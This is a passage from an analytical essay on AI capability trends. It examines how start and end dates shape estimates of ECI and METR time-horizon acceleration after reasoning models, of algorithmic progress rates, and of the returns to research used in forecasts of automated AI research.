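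The April date is hard to explain by reasoning models, because OpenAI released the first ones on 12 September 2024 and the 90% interval for the break ends on 19 August. Something else may have sped up progress that spring, or the date may be a side effect of requiring the trend lines to meet. If reasoning models brought a jump as well as a steeper slope, joined lines can reach the higher level only by turning upwards too early. In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning models and other models without requiring them to meet. When extended backwards, those lines cross in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model came out.

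The size of the acceleration depends on the start date chosen for the earlier period, because that date changes the two-point rate up to GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024. In the same ECI data, the rate from GPT-4 Turbo to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 was 16.6 points a year.

| Start | Points per year to April 2024 | Apparent acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher, December 2021 | 9.9 | 1.7x |
| GPT-3.5, March 2022 | 4.2 | 4x |
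| GPT-4, March 2023 | 1.4 | 12x |

GPT-4 was a large advance, and the top score barely changed over the next year. A window that starts with GPT-4 leaves out the advance but includes the flat year, much as a series that starts with AlexNet leaves out AlexNet's own contribution. The early scores are also imprecise (GPT-4's interval runs from 115 to 133), so the 12x figure is close to meaningless.

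### Eight curves, tested on later data

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is a more thorough test, with four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML V2, where models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

Epoch AI prepared each series in four ways. One keeps only the models that set a record. Another keeps the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. The other two are daily series. One carries the best score forward until the next record, and the other draws a straight line between records, so that a burst of releases doesn't look like faster progress.

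It then fitted eight curves to each version, with t as the number of years since the first observation:

| Curve | Form |
|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning models and other models |
| Line with at most one break | The data decide whether to include the break |
| Slowly accelerating line | a + t(b + c × ln t) |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 |
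| Exponential | a + b × e^(ct) |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t), which reaches infinity at t₀ |

A flexible curve can always follow past data closely, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. It used expanding windows, which have a fixed start and a moving end. For the ECI, the first window ended in June 2024. Epoch AI fitted every curve to the data up to then, compared the predictions with later scores, added one observation and repeated. The first windows for the other measures ended in January 2024 (METR), September 2024 (mathematics) and January 2025 (WeirdML). The main criterion, chosen in advance, was the typical error over the six months after each window ended.

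Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models predicted best on the first three measures. The line for reasoning models starts higher and is roughly two to three times as steep. The conclusion that progress accelerated held for all four ways of preparing the data.

The shape of the acceleration is much less certain. Epoch AI also dropped observations one at a time, or in blocks for the daily series, to see whether another curve would do better than the split. Several accelerating curves did about as well on individual measures. Some of them imply ever faster growth, whereas the split implies a new steady rate, so forecasts from the same data can diverge widely after a year or two. Anyone proposing the split in 2026 also already knew that progress had sped up around the time of the first reasoning models, which gives the split an advantage that testing on later data doesn't remove.

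WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single line fitted it best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained for such restricted conditions. But the series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily miss a break.

The three measures that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, and developers have targeted them. Progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have accelerated as much. The three measures also aren't fully independent, since the ECI includes mathematics and programming tests. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* suggests that the 2024 acceleration in the ECI and in METR's series may be a shared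 artefact of measurement, because the choice of tests depends partly on the models. This is hard to rule out, but such an artefact would have to affect a composite of many tests and a measure based on human working time in much the same way.

### METR's doubling times by start date

METR's estimates from January 2026 all end with the same models, so they isolate the effect of the start date:

| Data from | Doubling time | Growth in time horizon per year |
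|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6x |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9x |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17x |

The last two rows differ partly because time horizons grew little between GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, and a trend that starts in 2024 leaves out most of that slow period. METR's older estimates, which Epoch AI reproduces, put GPT-4's time horizon at 5.4 minutes in March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo's at 6.6 minutes in April 2024. By November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 289 minutes. Moving the start from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo shortens the two-point doubling time from 171 days to 109, because it removes over a year from the window but only 0.3 of the 5.8 doublings.

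In March 2026, METR corrected its modelling, which lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, or 0.32 doublings. Time horizons doubled nearly eight times from the start of 2024 to Claude Opus 4.5, at 89 days per doubling. Lowering Opus 4.5's time horizon by the full 20% would therefore lengthen the two-point doubling time only to about 93 days.

Later estimates of the doubling time are longer than 89 days but still shorter than those for the period before 2024. In the podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July, Wiblin gives a doubling time of seven months up to mid-2024 and four months since. Four months is about 122 days, or 8x growth a year. The fastest of METR's three estimates therefore probably overstated the pace of the following months. Newer data may not settle the matter, because the best models have reached the top of METR's range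 of tasks, where the test can no longer show whether the trend has changed. Wiblin gives only a broad range for what these models can do, tasks that take a person 12 to 24 hours.

### The ECI through 2026

The ECI has a longer record after the break. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI finds that the best reasoning models gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the best non-reasoning models. The reasoning line has 13 models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The non-reasoning line has 10, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. In September 2024 the reasoning line was 4.7 points higher, or about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate. The lines overlap for five months, so this jump doesn't depend only on comparing older models with newer ones.

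The trend for reasoning models is nearly straight. Calculated from only the first and last models in each period, the rate is 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. Starting instead with o1, released three months after o1-mini, lowers the earlier rate to 11.5 and makes progress appear to accelerate again after GPT-5.

The end date makes a smaller difference. No model released between Claude Fable 5 and the end of August beat Fable 5's score of 162.5, while the fitted line had reached 165.0 by then. The fit leaves out those months because it uses only record scores. Adding an observation of 162.5 in late August would lower the slope only slightly, from 14.2 to 13.6.

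Two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, topped the index on 17 November, according to Epoch AI's *Publications* page. If the trend from September continued, a record-setting model released on 12 November should score about 168.0, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174.1. Growth at 6 points a year since June would give 164.7, just inside the interval. The two models' scores therefore couldn't have distinguished the old rate from the new one unless they were well above the trend line.

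On 4 November, Epoch AI also switched to a Bayesian method for calculating the scores. It estimates a range of plausible capabilities for each AI model and reports the mean with a 90% interval. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model now needs at least four test scores between 10% and 90%, after normalization, to be included. Previously, any four scores were enough. The new rule can remove models that did very badly or very well on most of their tests, and these are most likely to come from the start or end of the series.

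The revision keeps Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the rate between June 2024 and August 2025 stays at 17.7 points a year. Other models' scores can change, which could alter the slope before 2024 or after GPT-5, and therefore the size of the acceleration. Earlier refits suggest the changes would be modest. Between the ECI data behind the April 2024 break and the data from September 2026, GPT-4 moved from 125.8 to 126.2 and Gemini 3 Pro from 154.0 to 153.1. Epoch AI's description of the new method gives no trend rates, so the rates of 6 and 14 points come from the old method.

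Any method will give less precise estimates for the newest scores if the tests become too easy. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with the private version of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In its simplified model, a score of 50% implies an ECI of 161.6 with an uncertainty of 0.75 points, while a score of 95% implies an ECI of 176 with an uncertainty of 4 points. Those 4 points equal over three months of progress at the recent rate, and the uncertainty falls on the observation that most influences the slope.

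### Why faster capability growth isn't faster algorithmic progress

Capability grows when developers use more compute and when they use it more efficiently. If k is the number of ECI points gained for each log point of compute, then:

capability growth = k × (growth of training compute + algorithmic progress)

Measuring the left-hand side more precisely doesn't separate the two terms on the right. Comparing models of different sizes in one family gives a rough value for k. Llama 3.1-405B scores 13.6 points more than the 8B version, which has about a fiftieth as many parameters and was trained on the same amount of text, so k is about 3.5 (13.6/ln 50.6). The same calculation for Llama 2 gives 6.6.

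From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the top score rose by 9.9 points a year. With the k from Llama 3.1, that means effective compute grew by 2.86 log points a year. Subtracting the 5x annual growth in training compute for the largest models, or 1.61 log points, leaves algorithmic progress of 3.5x a year. But Epoch AI's estimates imply that training compute grew by only about 1.6x a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Subtracting that instead leaves algorithmic progress of 11x a year for the same dates and scores.

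Reasoning models add another difficulty because their gains come partly from post-training compute and from compute used while answering. The Chinese developer DeepSeek provides an unusually clear example. Its reasoning model R1 started from the same pre-trained model as V3, which was released 25 days earlier. According to estimates compiled by Epoch AI, pre-training used 3.29 × 10²⁴ FLOP for both models. Later training stages used about 0.12 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3 and 0.73 × 10²⁴ for R1. Epoch AI's ECI scores are 133.1 for V3 and 139.7 for R1. This 6.6-point gain is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 2.7 using the k from Llama 2, or by 6.7 using the k from Llama 3.1.

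| What an efficiency series counts | R1's compute relative to V3 | Measured efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only, judged by how well the pre-trained model predicts text | 1.00x | None |
| Pre-training only, judged by test scores | 1.00x | 2.7x to 6.7x |
| All training, judged by test scores | 1.18x | 2.3x to 5.7x |

The first series excludes reasoning training. The second attributes the whole gain to software, although DeepSeek used six times as much compute on the later stages. The third accounts for that compute but not for the extra text that R1 generates for each answer, which probably matters more than the 18% difference in training compute. For DeepSeek's models, moving the end date of a pre-training-only series by less than a month would add either no gain or a gain of up to 6.7x, depending on how the researcher measures performance.

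Part of the correction would be for compute at the time of use. Wiblin reports an analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which found that the cost of completing METR's tasks had stayed at about 3% of what a person would charge. This is evidence against the idea that the recent gains came simply from spending more and more on each answer. But at a constant percentage, longer tasks still cost more. If the time horizon doubles every four months, the cost of a task at the frontier doubles about as fast. An efficiency series would need to measure the cost of the same task each year, as the price studies do.

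### From time horizons to 3.5x a year

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, made the most explicit conversion from a capability trend to a rate of algorithmic progress. They didn't assume a particular relationship between the time horizon and effective compute. Instead, they inferred a power law from the steady growth of time horizons and compute between 2019 and 2025, using a model in which experiment compute drives algorithmic progress. With all growth rates in log points per year, a power law means:

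growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + algorithmic progress)

The exponent γ is the percentage increase in the time horizon from 1% more training compute. Rearranging the equation gives:

algorithmic progress = growth of time horizon / γ − growth of training compute

To estimate γ, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the training recipe hardly changes. They inferred most of the time horizons from other test scores and measured those of the Llama models on METR's tasks. After adjusting for how well each model balanced size and data, they estimated γ at 0.454, which means that doubling training compute lengthens the time horizon by about 37%.

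The result was 1.265 log points a year, or about 3.5x. Whitfill and colleagues describe a steady seven-month doubling time from 2019 to 2025, which is 1.19 log points a year. The compute growth behind their result should then be about 1.35 log points, or 3.9x a year:

1.19 / 0.454 − 1.35 = 1.27

The 3.5x therefore rests on a window that starts with GPT-2 in 2019 and ends about a year after the first reasoning models. It gives one average rate across the break. Keeping γ and compute growth the same and changing only the doubling time shows how much this matters:

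| Time horizon trend | Doubling time | Implied algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 7 months | 3.5x a year |
| METR, from 2019 | 196 days | 4.5x |
| METR, from 2023 | 131 days | 18x |
| Since mid-2024 | 4 months | 25x |
| METR, from 2024 | 89 days | 136x |

Converting time-horizon growth into algorithmic progress magnifies the differences between time windows. Shortening the doubling time from seven months to four raises the growth rate of the time horizon by 75%, but it raises the estimate of algorithmic progress by about 155%, measured in log points, because the formula subtracts the same compute growth from both growth rates.

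The last rows aren't credible as rates of algorithmic progress. Only enormous compute growth in those years could bring 136x down to an ordinary figure, so the value of γ probably no longer applies. It comes from models that don't reason at length, and the equation has no term for compute used while answering. The equation also counts any training aimed at long coding tasks as an improvement in general efficiency. For DeepSeek's two models, METR's older estimates are 18 minutes for V3 and 27 for R1. The formula equates that difference with 2.3 times as much training compute and attributes nearly all of it to algorithms.

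Whitfill and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.667 to 3.614 log points, or 1.9x to 37x a year. The estimate for a four-month doubling time falls inside that interval. They found some sign that γ declines as models get larger, and the result is sensitive to γ. With a γ of 0.35 and everything else the same, algorithmic progress would be 7.7x a year. They also note that their 3.5x estimate closely matches the regression by Ho and colleagues for 2012 to 2023. The match is weak support for either estimate because the interval is so wide and the two studies use different windows and definitions of performance.

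### A steeper slope or several jumps

The ECI provides the strongest evidence for a lasting change of slope. If reasoning models had produced a single jump in September 2024 and growth had then returned to 6 points a year, the top score would have been about 148 in June 2026, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. METR's series also shows no return to the old rate, since it was doubling roughly every four months two years after the break.

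Several jumps close together could look much the same. Wiblin describes an example from Anthropic, which tracks its models on an internal version of the ECI. After two years of steady growth, Anthropic made about six months' progress in three months with Claude Mythos Preview. Over the next two months, up to the release of its successor, progress seems to have returned to its earlier rate, even though Anthropic's staff were using Mythos in their research. Wiblin's explanation is that Anthropic got ahead of its usual schedule by training a much larger model from scratch, perhaps with five times as many parameters. He expects similar jumps every year or two, but stresses that two data points aren't enough to settle the question. Such a jump would mostly reflect compute, so it is weak evidence about algorithmic progress.

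A third possibility is that capability grows steeply for some years and then slows. Compute for the later training stages was about 4% of pre-training compute for DeepSeek-V3 and 22% for DeepSeek-R1. For Grok 4, Epoch AI assumed between 10% and 100%. Developers can increase this ratio quickly while it is small, which makes capability grow faster than one would expect from total training compute. Once the later stages use most of the budget, their compute can grow no faster than the budget.

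A lasting change in capability growth is compatible with a one-time jump in efficiency. Reasoning training may have been a single invention that raised efficiency once and gave developers a productive new use for compute. Capability would then have kept rising quickly as they devoted more compute to it. On present evidence, this seems at least as plausible as a permanent acceleration in algorithmic progress, and it would help explain why capability trends look much smoother than efficiency estimates.

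The two accounts of capability growth predict different ECI scores for June 2027. If the slope of 14 points a year persists, the ECI line will reach 176 that month. If growth instead returns to 6 points a year after June 2026, the top score will be about 168, and it will have fallen below the 90% interval for a new record by early December 2026. Another jump from a larger model could hide such a slowdown for some months, so a forecaster would also need to look at the models released after the jump.

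Detecting a change in the rate of algorithmic progress requires a series that starts after September 2024, includes only reasoning models, holds performance fixed, and counts the compute used in all stages of training and in running the models. Because this series would leave out the switch to reasoning models, its rate should be close to the rate before 2024 if reasoning training was a one-time gain, and should stay high if algorithmic progress accelerated. MIRI's lines for higher scores, which start in December 2024 or later, still fall by 16x a year or more. But they mostly leave out post-training compute, so the fall could come from better algorithms or from more of that compute.

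## What the window does to estimated returns to research

Estimating the returns to research, r, requires two growth rates, one for efficiency and one for research input. The two rates often come from different sample windows. For example, a researcher may divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency over a decade by the growth rate of staff over three years. This mismatch matters because many estimates of r lie close to the threshold of 1.

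### From two growth rates to r

Most estimates use a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain productivity growth. Applied to AI, it is:

g_A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is efficiency, g_A is its growth rate in log points a year, R is current research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much the pace of progress rises with research effort. If λ is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the pace, for example because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how much harder further progress becomes as efficiency rises.

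Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time gives:

d ln(g_A)/dt = λ × g_R − β × g_A

Here g_R is the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency grows at a constant rate, the left side is zero, which means that growing effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty. Then:

r = λ/β = g_A/g_R

For example, if efficiency grows by 1.04 log points a year and research effort doubles every year (0.69 log points), r is the ratio of the two, 1.5. Under steady growth, current and cumulative effort grow at the same rate, so r also equals the number of efficiency doublings per doubling of cumulative research. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) calls this ratio the naive method and recommends it only for rough estimates.

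Without the assumption of a constant rate, the equation has an extra term:

r = g_A/g_R + [d ln(g_A)/dt] / (β × g_R)

The simple ratio is too low if progress sped up during the window, because the extra term is then positive, and too high if progress slowed down. Suppose that β is 1, research effort grows by 0.86 log points a year, and the growth rate of efficiency doubles over five years, a rise of 0.14 log points a year. The correction is then 0.14/0.86, or 0.16, which would raise a simple ratio of 1.07 to 1.23. If the growth rate halves instead, the correction is −0.16 and the ratio would fall to 0.91.

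Few researchers can apply this correction with confidence, because β is so uncertain. For image recognition, Erdil and colleagues give a central estimate of 0.99 and a 90% interval from 0.22 to 4.05. Across that interval, the correction for a doubling over five years falls from 0.72 to 0.04.

Estimating β separately from λ requires data that depart from steady growth. When efficiency and research effort both grow exponentially, the data determine only the ratio of the two exponents. Even a long window may not help. Erdil and colleagues found a correlation of 0.974 between US productivity and the number of researchers from 1948 to 2014. They calculate that these 67 years of data are about as informative as 3 independent observations for separating the exponents. They couldn't reject the possibility that research effort had no effect on productivity.

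The correction also requires g_R to cover everything that drives progress. If progress sped up because developers ran more experiments on more chips, but g_R is based only on staff counts, the estimate of r will be too high because the formula attributes the acceleration to high returns.

### When hiring takes off inside the window

Two matching windows can still give the wrong answer if research effort suddenly grows faster. Suppose that λ is 1 and that effort had grown by 0.21 log points (23%) a year for decades, then by 0.86 log points (about 2.4x) a year from late 2022. Cumulative effort responds more slowly because it includes all the earlier research. Over three years, its growth rate rises from 0.21 to 0.70 log points a year and averages 0.46.

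If r is really 1.5, efficiency grows by 1.5 × 0.46, or 0.69 log points a year. Dividing by 0.86 gives 0.80, which is on the wrong side of 1. (The error is smaller if λ is large, because recent effort then counts for much more than old effort.)

This example is probably too extreme. It implies that the growth rate of efficiency more than tripled in three years, while the regressions on language models showed no clear acceleration up to early 2025. But the direction of the error is relevant to AI because several measures of research input start with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, just as AI companies were beginning to expand quickly.

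### A slowdown in computer chess

Chess is a case where the simple ratio is much too high. Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program, from 2013 to 2024. They converted its gains in playing strength into equivalent savings in computing time. They measured research input by the number of tests that developers ran each day to check whether proposed changes made the program stronger.

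Efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, so the simple ratio is 2.4. The 255 observations of efficiency were also enough to fit the full model. The estimates are 0.392 for λ and 0.476 for β, which makes r about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

The correction explains the difference. With these exponents and growth rates, the growth rate of efficiency should have changed by:

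0.392 × 0.23 − 0.476 × 0.55 = −0.17 log points a year

The −0.17 means that the pace of progress fell by about 16% a year. Dividing it by β × g_R gives a correction of about −1.57, which lowers the ratio from 2.4 to 0.83. Someone with only the two average growth rates would have concluded that returns were far above the threshold.

The fitted estimate also has a weakness. In 2020 Stockfish began using a small neural network to judge positions, and its efficiency jumped. To test the model, Erdil and colleagues fitted it to the first 80% of the observations and predicted the rest. They chose 80% so that the jump would fall in the first part, because with an earlier cutoff the test would mostly have measured how well each version of the model allowed for jumps. Including research input improved the predictions only slightly. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*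 nevertheless gives chess more weight than the other software fields in the study, because chess is the only one with a detailed record of efficiency over time.

### Four efficiency rates and one measure of staff

Tadepalli asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. For this to happen in his model, automated research must become more efficient fast enough (g_A/g_R must exceed 1), and AI must take over the remaining human tasks fast enough.

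For g_R, he uses 0.86 log points a year. This is the average of two measures of staff growth since late 2022, one for OpenAI and one for AI companies more broadly. For g_A, he combines four estimates from very different periods:

| Efficiency estimate | Window | Log points per year | Divided by 0.86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open-weight models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 1.17 | 1.36 |
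| Regression on published language models | 2012–2023 | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Regression on image recognition | 2012–2022 | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Re-run experiments, gains that don't depend on scale | 2012–2023 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Tadepalli gives the cost estimate half the weight and each of the others a sixth. The weighted average is 0.92, so his central estimate of r is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The efficiency condition holds in 56% of his simulations, and both conditions hold in 49%. He doesn't treat the 49% as a real probability because the data are too weak to support one.

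He also warns that the growth rates come from different periods, citing the cost estimate and the growth in staff as an example. Those two periods match most closely, because the window for costs lies inside the window for staff. The mismatch is much worse for the three older estimates. Growth of 0.86 log points a year from 2012 to 2023 would have multiplied the number of research staff by nearly 13,000. The actual rate must have been lower, so the three older ratios probably understate the returns to research labour.

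Using only the cost estimate would avoid most of this problem and give an r of 1.36. But that estimate comes from a small set of models over 19 months, and its 90% interval corresponds to values of r from about 0.5 to 2.2. So a researcher has to choose between a short, noisy window that roughly matches the staff data and longer windows that don't match it.

In Tadepalli's simulations, uncertainty about the efficiency rate accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold. Learning the values of all five other inputs would remove only 24% of it. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth meet both conditions, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth. Lowering the central estimate of the ratio by about 6% would also bring it to the threshold of 1, and switching from the image-recognition rate to the language-model rate changes the ratio by more than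 that.

The simulations draw efficiency growth and research growth independently. In the Jones model, faster research growth leads to faster efficiency growth, so two rates from the same window should tend to be high or low together. Their ratio would then vary less than it does in the simulations.

The capability condition also depends on a start date, though the choice matters less there. Tadepalli uses METR's doubling time of 131 days since 2023, and his reason is that developers were applying frontier AI to research in that period. This gives a central estimate of 3.45 for the capability returns. The 196-day doubling time since 2019 would give about 2.3, and the 89-day doubling time since 2024 would give about 5.1. All three are well above 1. In his simulations, the growth of time horizons accounts for almost none of the uncertainty, but the simulations cover only the statistical error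 in the estimate since 2023, and the 196-day figure lies outside their 95% range.

### What slower staff growth would do

Tadepalli says research and engineering staff in the wider sector grow much more slowly, by about 23% a year (0.21 log points). He gives no period or source for this figure, so it is unclear whether it describes the decade before ChatGPT. If it does, the 2012–2023 ratio for language models rises from 1.15 to 4.8 and the ratio for image recognition from 1.07 to 4.4, both far above the top of his 95% interval.

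Conversely, r for language models would be 1 only if research input had grown by 0.99 log points a year, or roughly 50,000-fold in eleven years. No plausible count of researchers grew that much, though a measure that includes the compute used for experiments might come closer.

The right growth rate also depends on whose research counts. OpenAI's staff built on ideas from other companies and universities, so a count of its employees leaves out much of the relevant research. Erdil and colleagues point out that narrow measures often grow much faster than broad ones in a young field, because they start from a lower base. Chan and colleagues add that leaving out neighbouring fields distorts r only if research there grew at a different rate. In AI's case, it probably grew more slowly, so a narrow measure would make r too low.

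Image recognition is a rare case where an estimate from matched windows can be compared with one from mismatched windows. Erdil and colleagues used the same halving time as Tadepalli, 9 months, but counted people who wrote relevant papers over the same years as the efficiency gains. Their simple ratio of efficiency growth to author growth is 1.45, which implies that the number of authors grew by about 0.64 log points a year. Dividing the same efficiency rate by Tadepalli's growth in company staff since late 2022 gives 1.07. The two estimates also count different people, so the dates may not account for the whole gap.

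### Published estimates and their periods

Tadepalli compares his result with several earlier ones. Eth and Davidson give a range of 1 to 4 in Forethought's 2025 paper on automated AI research. Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate 1.2 using image recognition. Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate 1.26 for image recognition and 1.89 for language models, using the number of published authors as the research input. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a related condition based on how much improvements in AI raise research productivity.

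| Estimate | r, with range | Efficiency window | Research input window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, chess | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) | 2013–2024 | Same years |
| Erdil and colleagues, image recognition | 1.44 (0.82–2.42) | 2012–2022 | Same years |
| Erdil and colleagues, reinforcement learning | 1.58 (0.46–3.67) | 2015–2019 | Same years |
| Erdil and colleagues, logic solvers | 3.54 (1.28–6.90) | 1997–2018 | Same years |
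| Erdil and colleagues, linear programming | 1.08 (0.25–3.10) | 1998–2018 | Same years |
| Eth and Davidson | 1–4 | – | – |
| Davidson and Houlden, image recognition | 1.2 (0.4–3.6) | – | – |
| Ho and Whitfill, image recognition | 1.26 (0.73–2.09) | – | – |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 (1.07–3.21) | – | – |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 (0.45–2.52) | Four windows, 2012–2025 | Since late 2022 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | No r: 9% gain, threshold 15% | – | Since coding agents launched |

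(A dash in the rows for Eth and Davidson, Davidson and Houlden, and Ho and Whitfill means that Tadepalli's comparison gives no dates. The ranges are not all at the same confidence level.)

The estimates by Erdil and colleagues have the advantage of matching dates, but outside chess they use only one average efficiency growth rate per field, which can't show whether progress was speeding up or slowing down. Combining that rate with broad prior assumptions about λ and β lowered the estimate for linear programming from 1.51, the simple ratio, to 1.08, and the estimate for logic solvers from 4.17 to 3.54. These reductions depend heavily on the prior assumptions because each field has only a single growth rate.

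Another problem with the high estimate for logic solvers is that its numerator is the growth rate of hardware, applied to software. Erdil and colleagues used a study that found algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware to progress. They combined this finding with the traditional two-year doubling time for hardware to get a two-year doubling time for software.

The table's four central estimates for image recognition are 1.07, 1.2, 1.26 and 1.44, counting the one that divides Erdil and Besiroglu's rate by Tadepalli's staff growth. All are above 1, but every reported range extends well below it.

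Even if everyone agreed on r, the speed of an acceleration would depend on the current halving time, which varies with the window used to measure it. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results for three fields and get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Using these values and a halving time of 4.5 months from newer language models, they calculate that fully automated research would reach ten times today's pace after about 17 months. With the same returns, starting from the 8.4-month halving time for 2012 to 2023 would lengthen this to about 32 months.

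### AI as an uncounted research input

Cunningham and colleagues define acceleration as self-sustaining if a 1% increase in efficiency raises the yearly improvement, measured as an absolute amount, by more than 1%. This percentage response is an elasticity. Efficiency affects further improvement directly, by making ideas harder or easier to find, and indirectly, by making AI better at research. In the simple Jones model with fully automated research, the direct effect is 1 − β and the indirect effect is λ. The elasticity is their sum, which exceeds 1 when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when r is above 1.

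Cunningham and colleagues find, with current data, that each one-unit rise in AI capability on the ECI would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate the actual gain at around 9% since coding agents launched, based on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers. They describe this as a rough calculation and say the gain has been increasing, in which case an average over the whole period would understate the latest value.

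Their estimate also raises a problem for measuring research input by counting only human staff. At the recent rate of 14 ECI points a year, gains of 9% per point compound to 3.3x a year, or 1.2 log points, which is more than the 0.86 from hiring. Tadepalli leaves AI labour out of g_R because AI supplied only a small share of research input during his window. This is harder to defend for later end dates. Adding the full 1.2 log points would lower his ratio from 1.07 to about 0.45. That is surely too large a correction for a window that starts in 2022, and faster engineering doesn't speed up all research equally. But in a window covering 2025 and 2026, a researcher who counts only people could mistake AI's contribution for higher returns.

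Estimates of efficiency gains through 2026 also vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues say that algorithmic progress reduced the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. This is 0.94 log points a year, and dividing it by Tadepalli's figure for staff growth gives a ratio of 1.09. The NanoGPT speedrun's gain of 30x over the same years gives a ratio of 0.56. A very uncertain estimate of 300x, which includes better data, gives 0.95. Extending the window therefore hasn't settled whether r is above or below the threshold.

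### Compute grew in every window

Chan and colleagues object that all estimates of r for AI come from years in which developers were rapidly increasing their compute, whereas the threshold of 1 assumes that compute stays fixed. Choosing different dates cannot fix this. Some progress that researchers credit to software may have come from compute, or been possible only because compute was growing. If so, r would be lower once compute stopped growing. Epoch AI similarly notes that, over the longer history of software, hardware and software improved at similarly rapid rates, perhaps because better hardware let researchers explore more complex algorithms.

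Growth in compute can inflate estimated returns to research, because scale-dependent gains count toward the numerator of the ratio. The first total from Gundlach and colleagues, 6,930x for 2012 to 2023, equals 0.80 log points a year. Dividing that by staff growth of 0.86 log points a year gives a ratio of 0.93. Tadepalli excludes all scale-dependent gains, which leaves 2.6x and a ratio of 0.10.

That exclusion probably removes too much. The transformer would have raised efficiency even if compute had stopped growing in 2017, when its lead over the LSTM was already about 91x. Multiplying that lead by the later gains of 3.7x and 2.6x gives a total of nearly 900x and a ratio of about 0.72. All these ratios assume staff growth that is too fast for 2012 to 2023, so the differences between them are more informative than their levels. Removing only the part of the transformer's advantage that came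 from later compute growth lowers r by about a quarter.

Compute may also be missing from the denominator. AI researchers need chips to run experiments, and spending on those chips has grown faster than staff. Tadepalli reports a calculation by Ho and Whitfill that treats compute as two-thirds of research input:

g_R = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15 log points a year

With this rate, his central ratio falls from 1.07 to 0.80, and even 0.80 applies to doubling staff and experiment compute together. If automated researchers multiply while experiment compute stays fixed, only a third of the research input grows, so on the same assumptions the relevant return is 0.33 × 0.80, or about 0.26. Chan and colleagues also note that r is lower when only labour increases.

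Cutting the AI estimates in the table to a third would put nearly all of them below 1, including Ho and Whitfill's 1.89. Only the upper part of Eth and Davidson's range would stay above it. Most choices of dates couldn't produce a change this large. But the cut assumes that labour and compute contribute in constant proportions, and studies differ on how easily one can replace the other. Tadepalli cites two estimates by Whitfill and Wu (2025) of the elasticity of substitution, which is higher when the inputs are easier to swap. They found 2.58 when they counted all research compute, which implies that extra researchers could largely make up for a lack of chips. The estimate was −0.10, effectively zero, when they counted only experiments at the scale of leading models, in which case extra researchers couldn't make up for the lack at all.

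Which case applies depends on whether small experiments can reveal what works in large models. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers already extrapolate from very small training runs, and that more research could improve these extrapolations. More efficient software could also reduce the compute each experiment needs. But they note that this may not help if developers use the same software to train larger models and experiments have to grow with them.

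Other factors may make existing estimates of r too low. Most estimates leave out improvements in post-training and in the tools that help models carry out tasks. They also treat a more capable AI researcher as equivalent to some number of weaker ones, but Chan and colleagues argue that even a very large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. If so, capability gains would add more to research than these estimates assume. Either problem could offset the bias from compute growth, but nobody has measured the effects well enough to know which is larger.

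The missing-compute problem affects the chess estimate less, because that estimate uses the number of tests as its research input. The estimate is also below 1, though not by a statistically significant margin. However, improving a chess program may be a poor guide to improving language models, and the return on running more tests isn't the same as the return on adding researchers while testing capacity stays fixed.

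The objection also matters less for forecasts in which compute keeps growing. An estimate based on 2012 to 2025 can reasonably guide forecasts for another period of similarly fast compute growth, even if it overstates what software could achieve alone. Epoch AI stresses that acceleration from software alone requires much stronger conditions than acceleration from software and hardware together.

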